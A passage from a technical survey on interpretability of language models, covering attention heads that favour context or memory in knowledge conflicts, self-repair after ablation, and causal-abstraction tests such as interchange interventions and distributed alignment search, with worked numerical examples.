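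In Pythia-6.9B, some heads favour the context for some subjects and memory for others. Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 supported the prompt's false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. On average, it added only 0.03 to the false answer's lead, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search for heads with large average contributions would miss it, although it matters on individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the main heads varied in strength between categories, but each always favoured the same source.

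### Heads that change sides with the form of the conflict

The tests so far mostly used a single false sentence. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared this with a fluent passage that elaborates on the false claim and gives made-up evidence for it. They studied Gemma-2b, a small Google model, on questions about capitals. They first removed each head by itself and ranked the heads by how much this changed the probability of the prompt's answer when the conflict was a single sentence. Then they measured the effect of removing the top four heads when the prompt contained the passage:

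| Head removed | Single sentence: change in prompt's answer | Single sentence: change in stored answer | Passage: change in prompt's answer | Passage: change in stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

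Two of the four heads had opposite effects with a single false sentence and with the passage. Removing head 3 of layer 9, for example, made the false capital more probable with the sentence but less probable with the passage.

Li and colleagues call all four "context heads" and describe the two that reversed as becoming "memory heads" when the prompt contains the passage. But if removing a head makes the prompt's answer more probable, the head was lowering that answer's probability, which on the usual definition makes it a memory head. Either the label or the description of the numbers seems to be the wrong way round. The reversal doesn't depend on the label, because the sign of the effect differs between the two kinds of prompt.

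A more serious doubt is that some of the reversal could come from general damage. With the passage in the prompt, Gemma gave the stored capital a probability of only 0.03. When a model strongly favours one answer, damage to almost any part of the network is likely to make that answer less probable. Li and colleagues found this effect when they removed whole attention or feed-forward blocks. Removing nearly any block made the stored answer more probable when the passage was present, and less probable when the model was asked a plain question with no conflict. General damage can't explain the whole pattern, though, because removing the other two heads still made the prompt's answer more probable even with the passage.

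Removing several heads together was also less effective than one would expect if each head had a fixed role. Li and colleagues first found heads whose individual removal made the stored answer more probable. They then intervened on more and more of these together, with the passage in the prompt. The probability of the stored capital rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head and 0.24 with three, but fell back to 0.14 with ten. Heads in later layers read what earlier heads have written, so removing an early head can change what a later one does. (Later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing one, which makes such results harder to interpret.)

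### How one head can do both jobs

Li and colleagues worked out a small example in which a single head both copies and recalls. Their transformer has two layers with one head each, and it has to solve two tasks. One is to give the stored answer for a subject, and the other is to repeat the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word.

The first head marks each word with the word that came before it. At the last position, the second head gives a score of C₁ to the word that followed the trigger and C₂ to the subject. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights proportional to e^C₁ and e^C₂. The head's output matrix then turns the word after the trigger into itself, with strength C₃, and the subject into its stored answer, with strength C₄. If a prompt contains both, the model gives the stored answer when

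e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄

and otherwise repeats the word from the prompt.

Suppose, for illustration, that C₁ is 3, C₂ is 2, and both strengths are 1. The copied word gets a weight of e³ ≈ 20.1 and the stored answer gets e² ≈ 7.4, so the model copies. If a researcher removes the first head, the word after the trigger no longer carries its mark. That word's score drops from 3 to 0, and its weight from 20.1 to 1. The second head is unchanged, but it now favours the stored answer by 7.4 to 1.

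Both heads would look like context heads in the original network, because copying depends on each of them. But removing both to get the stored answer would also remove the only part that could supply it. This may be why removing more heads in Gemma sometimes worked less well.

Li and colleagues also proved that ordinary training can produce a head like the second one. The proof makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the first layer has already learned its job, that attention is linear, and that the vectors for different words are exactly at right angles. It shows that a head with both jobs is possible and fairly natural, but not how common such heads are in real models.

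### Choosing heads that stay on one side

The same study contains the best evidence that some heads are consistent. Li and colleagues' method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), uses only heads whose effect has the same direction, or is zero, whether the prompt contains no conflict, a single false sentence or a conflicting passage. Four example prompts were enough to choose these heads. JuICE first runs the model normally and records the chosen heads' outputs. It then runs the model again and adds a scaled copy of each recorded output, positive for some heads and negative for others. Because the recordings come from the normal run, changing one head does not distort the recorded output of another.

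On Gemma, averaged over six subjects, the results were as follows:

| Share of true answers | No conflict | Single false sentence | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Jin and colleagues' head removal | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Same heads as JuICE approach, one run only | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Li and colleagues chose the heads for JuICE using only questions about capitals, and the same heads also worked for questions about athletes' sports and companies' founders. So some heads have a steady influence, and researchers can find them by checking each head on more than one kind of prompt.

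Removing the heads that Jin and colleagues' method classes as context heads lowered Gemma's accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions with no false statement. On questions about book authors, accuracy fell from 73% to 33%. At least some of those heads must have been helping the model to recall facts. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell by only about two points, so the overlap between heads that use context and heads that recall facts seems to differ from model to model.

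### How much depends on the wording

Fouilhé and colleagues measured what models answer, not which heads are responsible, but any explanation based on heads would have to account for the large effects of wording they found. Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital after a plain question, but gave it 95% of the time in a sentence that began "Of course". For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.1% to 95.2%. The abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect, a figure that appears to come from an experiment on Pythia models alone.

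Irrelevant text also affected how often models took their answer from the prompt. In Pythia-2.8B, adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of such answers from 29% to 93%. In the smallest Ministral-3 base model, a similar paragraph lowered it by almost 39 points. The one change that the researchers found to have a consistent direction was a passage supporting the false claim, which made the prompt's answer more common in all 31 models.

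None of these changes affects which capital the model has stored or which one the prompt states. They are compatible with the idea of context heads and memory heads, because attention weights depend on the whole prompt and a head can be active with one wording and nearly inactive with another. But a list of heads and their average strengths would not predict Qwen3-14B's answer. The features of the wording that make the heads more or less active matter at least as much as the heads themselves.

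Even Yu's finding about common countries holds for only some models. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear relationship between a country's frequency and stored answers in 17 of the 31 models, and none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. These models may have seen so much text in training that they learned even rare countries well. The frequencies are also estimates from a general word list, which might not match the models' training data.

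### What remains of the two kinds

The name "context head" has proved a more accurate description of what a head does than "memory head". Several heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, and at least one in Llama 3.1 8B, favour a word stated in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, they do so by reading that word and raising its logit. A researcher can check this for a single head by changing the word in the prompt.

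The term "memory head" covers at least two operations. Some heads, such as the subject heads in the work on additive recall, read a subject such as "The Colosseum" and raise the scores of words associated with it. Others read a word in the prompt and lower its score. Both kinds favour the true answer when the prompt contains a false one, but only the first draws on a stored fact about the subject. If the prompt contains the true answer, the second kind lowers that answer's score. Naming heads after the operation ("subject head" or "copy suppressor") would distinguish these operations, and would also separate copying from recall in Jin and colleagues' prompts with both a true and a false statement.

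Conflicts between two stored facts are a useful comparison, because there is no context to favour. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models further on short biographies of invented people, some of whom appeared twice with different universities or employers. They took the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two answers and discarded those that contributed strongly to both. This left about 7 to 14 heads per question, depending on the model, and only 5 to 11 for contradictions about real-world facts. A head that contributes strongly to both answers may simply promote university names in general, as relation heads promote country names, without favouring either answer.

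Pham and colleagues also looked for heads involved in most conflicts, selecting those among the top contributors in at least half of the questions. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a version of the model that had not been exposed to the contradictions. This changed the answer in only 3% to 29% of real-world conflicts and 5% to 52% of invented ones. They see this as a sign, but not proof, that different facts rely on different circuits, since a finer search might still find a shared one.

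For most heads, then, a label such as "context head" holds only for a particular set of prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, L24H5 would count as a context head on prompts about places but not on prompts about languages.

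## Self-repair and what removing a component can show

If recall and copying are rival processes, disabling one should leave the other to produce its answer alone. Much of the case for context heads and memory heads depends on ablations of this kind, including the head removals by Ortu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. This reasoning assumes that the rest of the model works as before, which is often false in a transformer because removing one head changes what the later layers read. Later components often compensate for part of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

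### Direct and total effect

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit for "Google". If a researcher removes the head and holds every other component's output where it was, the logit falls by 2.0. This is the head's direct effect. If the later layers are free to respond, the logit might fall by only 0.6, which is the total effect. The later layers have supplied the other 1.4:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's own contribution = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

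Direct logit attribution estimates direct effects, while ordinary ablation measures total effects. Ranking heads by ablation would place this head below one that adds 1.0 and whose removal later layers don't compensate for.

Whether 0.6 understates the head's importance depends on where the 1.4 came from:

- **A backup.** Another head added 0.3 before the removal and adds 1.7 after it. The two heads together contributed 2.3, and 1.7 remains.
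- **An eraser.** A later component read the head's output and subtracted 1.4 from the logit. The pair contributed 0.6, and nothing remains, because the eraser has nothing left to erase.

If a later component is an eraser, which removes part of the head's output, 0.6 is a fair measure of the head's contribution to the intact network. If it is a backup, which compensates when the head is removed, 0.6 understates that contribution, because the head was producing most of the effect. The total effect of ablation is the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the later components to tell them apart.

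### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the first case of self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They worked out how GPT-2 small continues a sentence that mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.56 logits on average, largely because three "name mover" heads attend to the name that appears only once and copy it. When the researchers replaced the output of all three heads with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people, this difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. The researchers named these heads backup name movers and guessed that dropout was responsible for them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so the rest may learn to work without them.

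Dropout can't be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then added more to the logit of the model's top word. They called this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered that logit, also lowered it less. The model therefore had both backups and erasers, and in the middle layers their responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

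Dropout may still contribute in some models. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one of the name movers grew as researchers trained the model further on the same task. It suggests dropout as one reason but does not test this.

### Normalisation and anti-erasure neurons

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several model families running on ordinary text. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

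One cause they found is the normalisation step before the final matrix, because removing a head usually shrinks the number that the model divides by. If s is the original divisor and s′ the new one,

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in the head's contribution

If a head contributed 2.0 to a logit of 15 and the ratio s/s′ is 1.05, removing the head changes the logit by 0.05 × 15 − 1.05 × 2.0 = −1.35. The logit therefore falls by 0.65 less than the head contributed, although no later component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but cautioned that the figure is rough. The same formula applies to the difference between two logits. With a lead of 2.5, the rescaling would add back only 0.125, so experiments that report logit differences are less affected.

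The other cause is anti-erasure, in which neurons that had been cancelling a head's output stop doing so when the head is removed. Few neurons matter for any one token. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer compensated for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that matter vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

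Some attention heads also act as erasers. L10H7 and L11H10, the copy-suppressing heads that favour "Apple" in the iPhone prompts, also lowered the logit of "Mary" in Wang and colleagues' sentences. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in one setting to copy suppression.

### Whether backups switch on

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair would ever have a single mechanistic explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In their account, later components always respond to the earlier signal, and ablation only reveals that response.

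Their main experiments used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to graded values. A dose of +1 was the normal value, −1 was the value for the opposite kind of statement, and 0 was halfway between. A component that switches on only in an emergency should contribute a constant amount until the signal gets weak enough, and then jump. Most contributions instead followed a straight line:

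contribution = own value + γ × dose

For example, a component with an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −2 contributes −1.5 normally and +0.5 when the signal is gone. An ordinary ablation would record a rescue worth 2.0, although the component followed the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The researchers note that another smooth curve might fit as well. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, perhaps because swapping in a value from a similar statement doesn't necessarily shrink the stream.

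Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small's name task also followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The backups can have negative slopes and still favor "Mary" in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that the backups added 0.57 to the lead of "Mary" before they removed the name movers, and 1.68 afterwards. The name movers' signal had been reducing the backups' contribution. The overall lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

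### Self-repair in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and self-repair may not work in the same way in large ones. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed similar amounts of name-copying from Pythia models of different sizes. They then repeated the removal while holding selected later heads at their normal outputs. In logits, the results at the two extremes were:

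| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss when later components can respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss with backups held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backups and copy suppressors held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

Pythia-410M recovered completely and improved slightly. Most of its recovery came from copy suppressors, which had been subtracting about 1.1 logits before the damage, compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B. Pythia-12B also had active backups, but much more of the damage reached its output.

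*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that, across models of several sizes, removing the five strongest induction heads, which copy repeated text, destroyed up to 63.7% of a model's gain from repetition, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. However, Gupta and colleagues matched the size of the damage, whereas this paper removed five heads whatever the model's size. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, and GPT-2 large has 720. For context-memory conflicts, this means that removing a few copying heads from a larger model may leave most of its copying intact.

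Some circuits may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that handled the concept of animacy in each of four models and repeated the search. It found almost nothing to replace the circuit, but notes that the search could have missed a more widely distributed backup.

### One process or two

Wang and colleagues imagined a network with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can produce the right answer alone. If a researcher removes one, the answer stays the same. In Marr and Poggio's terms, this network has two mechanisms but one algorithm, much as two cashiers who add up bills the same way use one method.

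The backup heads seem to respond to the same signal from earlier layers as the name movers. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups started moving names themselves. Four of the eight backups also behave much like name movers. The two sets of heads share their earlier steps and favour the same name, whereas rival processes would each need their own steps from the input to different responses. It makes more sense to treat the name movers and backups as one process that the network can carry out in more than one place.

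The case for calling the backups a second process would be stronger if they failed on different sentences from the main circuit. The main circuit finds the right name partly by detecting which name is repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeated Mary's name, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. A route that relied on grammar instead of repetition might not have failed on these sentences.

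Finding a second circuit in an intact network is not enough either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of some small networks trained on logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour without error, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

### Double dissociation without separate modules

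Self-repair can hide a process that exists, but removing a component can also lead researchers to infer a process that doesn't. Neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects people's abilities, has an example of this risk. In a double dissociation, one patient loses ability A but keeps B, while another loses B but keeps A. This can't be explained by one ability simply being easier, and many researchers took it as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each.

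Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced the same pattern by damaging an artificial neural network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place impaired its reading of abstract words more, and damage in another impaired its reading of concrete words more, although the network had no separate component for either.

Suppose that unit X adds 3 to the score for task A and 1 to the score for task B, while unit Y adds 1 to A and 3 to B. Each task succeeds if its score is at least 2. Without X, task A scores 1 and fails, while task B scores 3 and succeeds. Without Y, task A succeeds and task B fails. Both units contribute to both tasks, but a researcher who recorded only success and failure would conclude that each task had its own unit.

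The rival-process description predicts a double dissociation between recall and copying. Jin and colleagues found roughly this pattern with their memory heads and context heads. But in Gemma, the heads their method classed as context heads also contributed to ordinary recall, just as unit X contributes to task B. Removing X lowers task B's score from 4 to 3, but the task still succeeds, so the overlap can be seen in the score but not in the printed answer.

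### Self-repair and the five kinds of conflict

The evidence for a split output comes from the intact model's probabilities, so self-repair doesn't affect it. Opposed contributions are easy to misread when one component erases another's output, as in the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied.

Self-repair creates two problems for testing whether rival processes compete inside a model. If GPT-2 small still outputs "Google" without its main copying heads, other heads may have taken over the copying. If it outputs "Apple" instead, the network has a route to "Apple", but that route may have been inactive until the heads were removed, and so not competing when the model output "Google".

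Rescaling and linear responses produce compensation without any component that detects interference, much as closing one of two open taps makes water flow faster from the other. The fact that later components adjust when something goes wrong therefore doesn't by itself show that the model monitors conflict.

Self-repair may not show that a model is aiming at the right answer, though the word "repair" suggests it and finding another way to the same result is ordinarily evidence of an aim. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models were repairing themselves intentionally, but their results on normalisation made them doubt it. They also expected that if heads that lowered the right answer's score were removed, later components would offset the change and lower the score again. An aim of answering correctly would not explain that.

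### What ablation can still establish

If a response survives the removal of some heads, the rest of the network can produce it without them. If the response disappears, it depended on those heads, provided that equally severe damage elsewhere doesn't have the same effect. A small change is the hardest result to interpret, because the heads may have been unimportant or later components may have compensated for their removal.

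Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by removing backups together with the main heads. In GPT-2 small, this did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals. But backups are hard to find. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head if researchers only examine heads one at a time in the intact model. Their method measures the effect of removing each head, both with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the figure was only 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads were missing. Outside the name task, the rankings agreed only weakly with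 direct measurements of repair.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much later heads compensate by holding them at their normal outputs. Gong and colleagues found that holding the eight known backups fixed removed a further 0.57 logits. In a separate test, they held the normalisation factor constant and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling did not cause most of it.

The result of removing a component also depends on what replaces its output. Replacing a head's output with zeros can put the network in a state that no prompt would produce, and its response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or keeping the normalisation factor fixed. Interchange interventions replace a state with one from a carefully matched prompt, and Ahmad and colleagues extend this method with doses that vary the size of the change.

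## Causal tests for counting distinct processes

Ablation can show what a network is able to do without some of its parts, but counting the processes in the intact network requires a criterion for when two processes are distinct. Philosophers who analyse causation in terms of interventions count two processes as distinct if someone could change either without changing the other. An alarm clock's bell and hands are distinct by this criterion, because a repairer can disconnect the bell without stopping the hands, or remove the hands without silencing the bell. The hour and minute hands are not distinct, because gears connect them and turning one turns the other.

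The philosopher James Woodward calls this kind of requirement modularity. In a modular causal description, one can change the rule for one part without changing the rules for the others. Those other parts can still produce different outputs under the same rules, so self-repair, in which later parts change their output, need not violate modularity.

Under Carl Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability, a part belongs to a process if changing the part changes the process and starting the process changes the part. For example, an attention head belongs to copying if altering its output alters how often the model copies, and if prompts that call for copying alter its output. The computer's power supply fails this test because, although cutting the power stops the copying, giving the model a word to copy doesn't change the power supply in any relevant way.

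Both criteria are too easy to satisfy at a small scale. A researcher can set any neuron to any value without changing its neighbours, so applying the criteria literally would yield thousands of processes in GPT-2 small. It is harder to test whether a few named parts, such as "recall" and "copying", correctly describe what thousands of neurons do together.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal condition for this. It treats both the network and a simple algorithm as causal models, each a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and leaves the rules for the others unchanged.

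To compare the two models, a researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and ignores any neurons left over. The researcher also needs a translation, τ, from the activations in each group to the value of the matching variable. With N for the network and H for the algorithm, H is an abstraction of N if

τ(N_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the algorithm. The two results have to be the same.

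The translation may discard detail. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that learns to peck at anything red. It pecks at both crimson and scarlet, so a good model of it needs only one value for the two shades.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers can't try every intervention on a large network, so they mostly use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. They run the network on a base input, replace the activations of a group of neurons with those from a source input, make the matching swap in the algorithm, and compare the outputs.

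For example, suppose the input is four shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and then whether these two results agree. With the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". In the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. If we swap that result into the base computation, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes "true". If the network follows this algorithm, giving the right neurons their values from the source input should also make it answer "true".

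Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the two agree:

accuracy = swaps with the same output from network and algorithm / all swaps tried

Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, and so 6,561 pairs of base and source. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure is just ordinary accuracy. The other pairs provide evidence that can't be obtained from outputs alone.

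An algorithm that scores 100% is an exact abstraction on the swaps tried, and researchers treat a lower score as a degree of approximation. But the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025), so a high score may only mean that the swaps were easy to predict.

### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread one variable over several neurons, and then no group of neurons will match it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that answers "true" only if its two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

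h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when p = 1 and q = 1, and below 1.8 for any other input.

Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ represents p. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source is p = 1, q = 1, so swapping p alone should make the answer "true". But swapping h₁ combines 0.60 from the source with the base's h₂ of 0.94. These add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". If the researcher first rotates the two hidden values back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives "true".

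Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of rotated coordinates for each variable. The search then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied a version of the method to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

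On a small network trained on the task with two pairs, the best rotation scored 100% for the obvious algorithm, while the best search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stores the first object and does the remaining computation in the last step. This algorithm also solves the task perfectly, but it never scored above 55%, where chance is 50%. A score is much more informative when a rival algorithm gives the same answers on ordinary inputs but does worse on the swaps.

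In their second experiment, they trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. An algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", scored 100%. However, the coordinates that seemed to hold this relation split almost perfectly into two sets, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored the two words separately, and only later layers combined them to work out the relation. Similarly, a swapped state that seems to hold a "selector" between prompt and memory might just contain the words from which later layers work out the answer.

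### A selector or a set of scores

The same approach can separate two accounts of the iPhone prompt. Model A has a context answer C, a stored answer M and a selector S:

- stated sentence → C
- subject → M
- subject → S
- C, M and S → answer

If S is "memory", the answer is M, and otherwise it is C. Model B has only a score for each possible answer, and the highest score wins:

- stated sentence and subject → one score per answer → answer

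In an invented example, model B gives a word a score of 3 if the prompt states it. The stored answer scores 2 for the iPhone and the Xbox, but 5 for the PlayStation, whose maker is stored more strongly. Every other word scores 0. In model A, the selector is set to "memory" whenever the stored fact is strong enough to score more than 3. The prompts state that Google developed the iPhone, Nintendo the Xbox and Nokia the PlayStation. Both models answer Google, Nintendo and Sony, and we could not distinguish them with any ordinary prompt.

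Swaps can. The table lists what each model predicts when a researcher transfers part of the internal state from the PlayStation prompt.

| Experiment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone prompt, no swap | Google | Google |
| iPhone prompt, stored answer swapped (M in A, Sony's score in B) | Google | Sony |
| iPhone prompt, S swapped in A or Google's score in B | Apple | Apple |
| Xbox prompt, same state swapped as in the row above | Microsoft | Nintendo |

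Swapping the stored answer distinguishes the two models. In model A, M changes from "Apple" to "Sony", but the selector is still on "context", so the answer stays "Google". In model B, the swap also brings in Sony's score of 5, which beats Google's 3, so the answer becomes "Sony". This test applies the interventionist criterion. A researcher can change which answer the network recalls without changing whether recall decides the output in model A, but not in model B, where a single number determines both.

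The result in the third row has two possible explanations. Setting the selector to "memory" gives "Apple", but so does replacing Google's score with the 0 it has in the PlayStation prompt. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the model has a selector when the swap had only removed the support for one word. The Xbox prompt distinguishes the two explanations because Google's score is irrelevant there, while a real selector works for any product.

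Suppose the network works like model B, and a researcher tests model A by swapping the stored answer between all nine base-source pairs of these three prompts. Model A predicts the output correctly for the three pairs in which base and source are the same, and for the two in which the iPhone and Xbox prompts exchange states. It is wrong about the other four. Its interchange accuracy is therefore 5/9, or 56%, although its accuracy on ordinary prompts is 100%.

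A supporter of model B could add a variable that sets how much any stated answer counts. But that variable would itself be a controller, one that varies by degree, whereas S is either on or off. Researchers could distinguish the two by setting the state to intermediate values, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their doses. If the controller is on or off, the iPhone and PlayStation prompts would change answers at the same setting, but if it varies by degree, the PlayStation prompt would give its stored answer sooner because that fact is stronger.

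Even a network that fits model B could contain competing processes, if separate steps compute the scores of "Google" and "Apple". Testing this requires swapping internal states earlier in the network. If the steps are separate, replacing the state for the subject "iPhone" with one for "Xbox" should change the recalled answer from "Apple" to "Microsoft" without changing the copied answer. Replacing the state for the stated word should change only the copied answer.

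### Several algorithms can fit one network

The test might support model A and some incompatible algorithm equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or looking separately for each of the two cases in which the inputs differ.

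The researchers counted 56 such algorithms that a network of this depth could implement. They tested only two of them and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of their networks had exactly one perfect match.

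Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network, so several explanations can be acceptable. That standard is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change the model's answers, but it doesn't help with counting processes, because one acceptable explanation might describe two processes and another only one.

A more promising reply is that these networks had a very simple task. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from small random noise the researchers added. With so few inputs, many algorithms are consistent with the result of every swap. When they trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but it stopped falling after about four functions. A language model answers questions about thousands of subjects, each of which could rule out some algorithms. Méloux and colleagues accept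 that large models might behave differently but argue that somebody has to demonstrate it. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Researchers can count processes without identifying a unique algorithm, however. If every algorithm that fits the network has separate variables for the copied and the recalled answer, the count is the same whichever algorithm is right. But researchers test only the algorithms they have thought of, so they may miss one that fits without separate variables.

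### Maps that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and reflections. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some evidence suggests that networks store certain information in more complicated ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers allow any invertible map. They proved that, under a few fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that every layer preserves complete information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.

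Roughly, the map computes what the network was supposed to compute. Because the layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can identify that input, calculate the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose a layer state that produces this answer. Models A and B would then both score 100% on the same network, and the experiment in the table could not distinguish between them.

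This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested flexible maps on Pythia models, using the task in which GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John". The maps scored 100% on untrained models with random weights, and also fitted models of 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task. Maps limited to rotations and reflections scored close to 100% only after training.

One remedy is to keep the maps simple, and Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem doesn't arise for linear maps. They still see a dilemma, because a simple map may miss information that the network uses, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. But for claims about processes inside a model, a test that misses some evidence is better than one that every claim passes.

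Simple maps still need a control. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that their rotation search couldn't raise the score in small random networks, but raised it above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. Language models have large hidden layers, so a researcher should run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and compare the scores.

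Testing a map on new examples is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on unseen inputs, but they measured their 100% scores on examples kept out of the map's training. Those examples had the same form as the training ones, so a more demanding test would use different wordings and subjects.

### Patches that activate an unused route

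Even a simple map can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, the hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the number. The first unit also contains it, but nothing reads that unit. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always 0.

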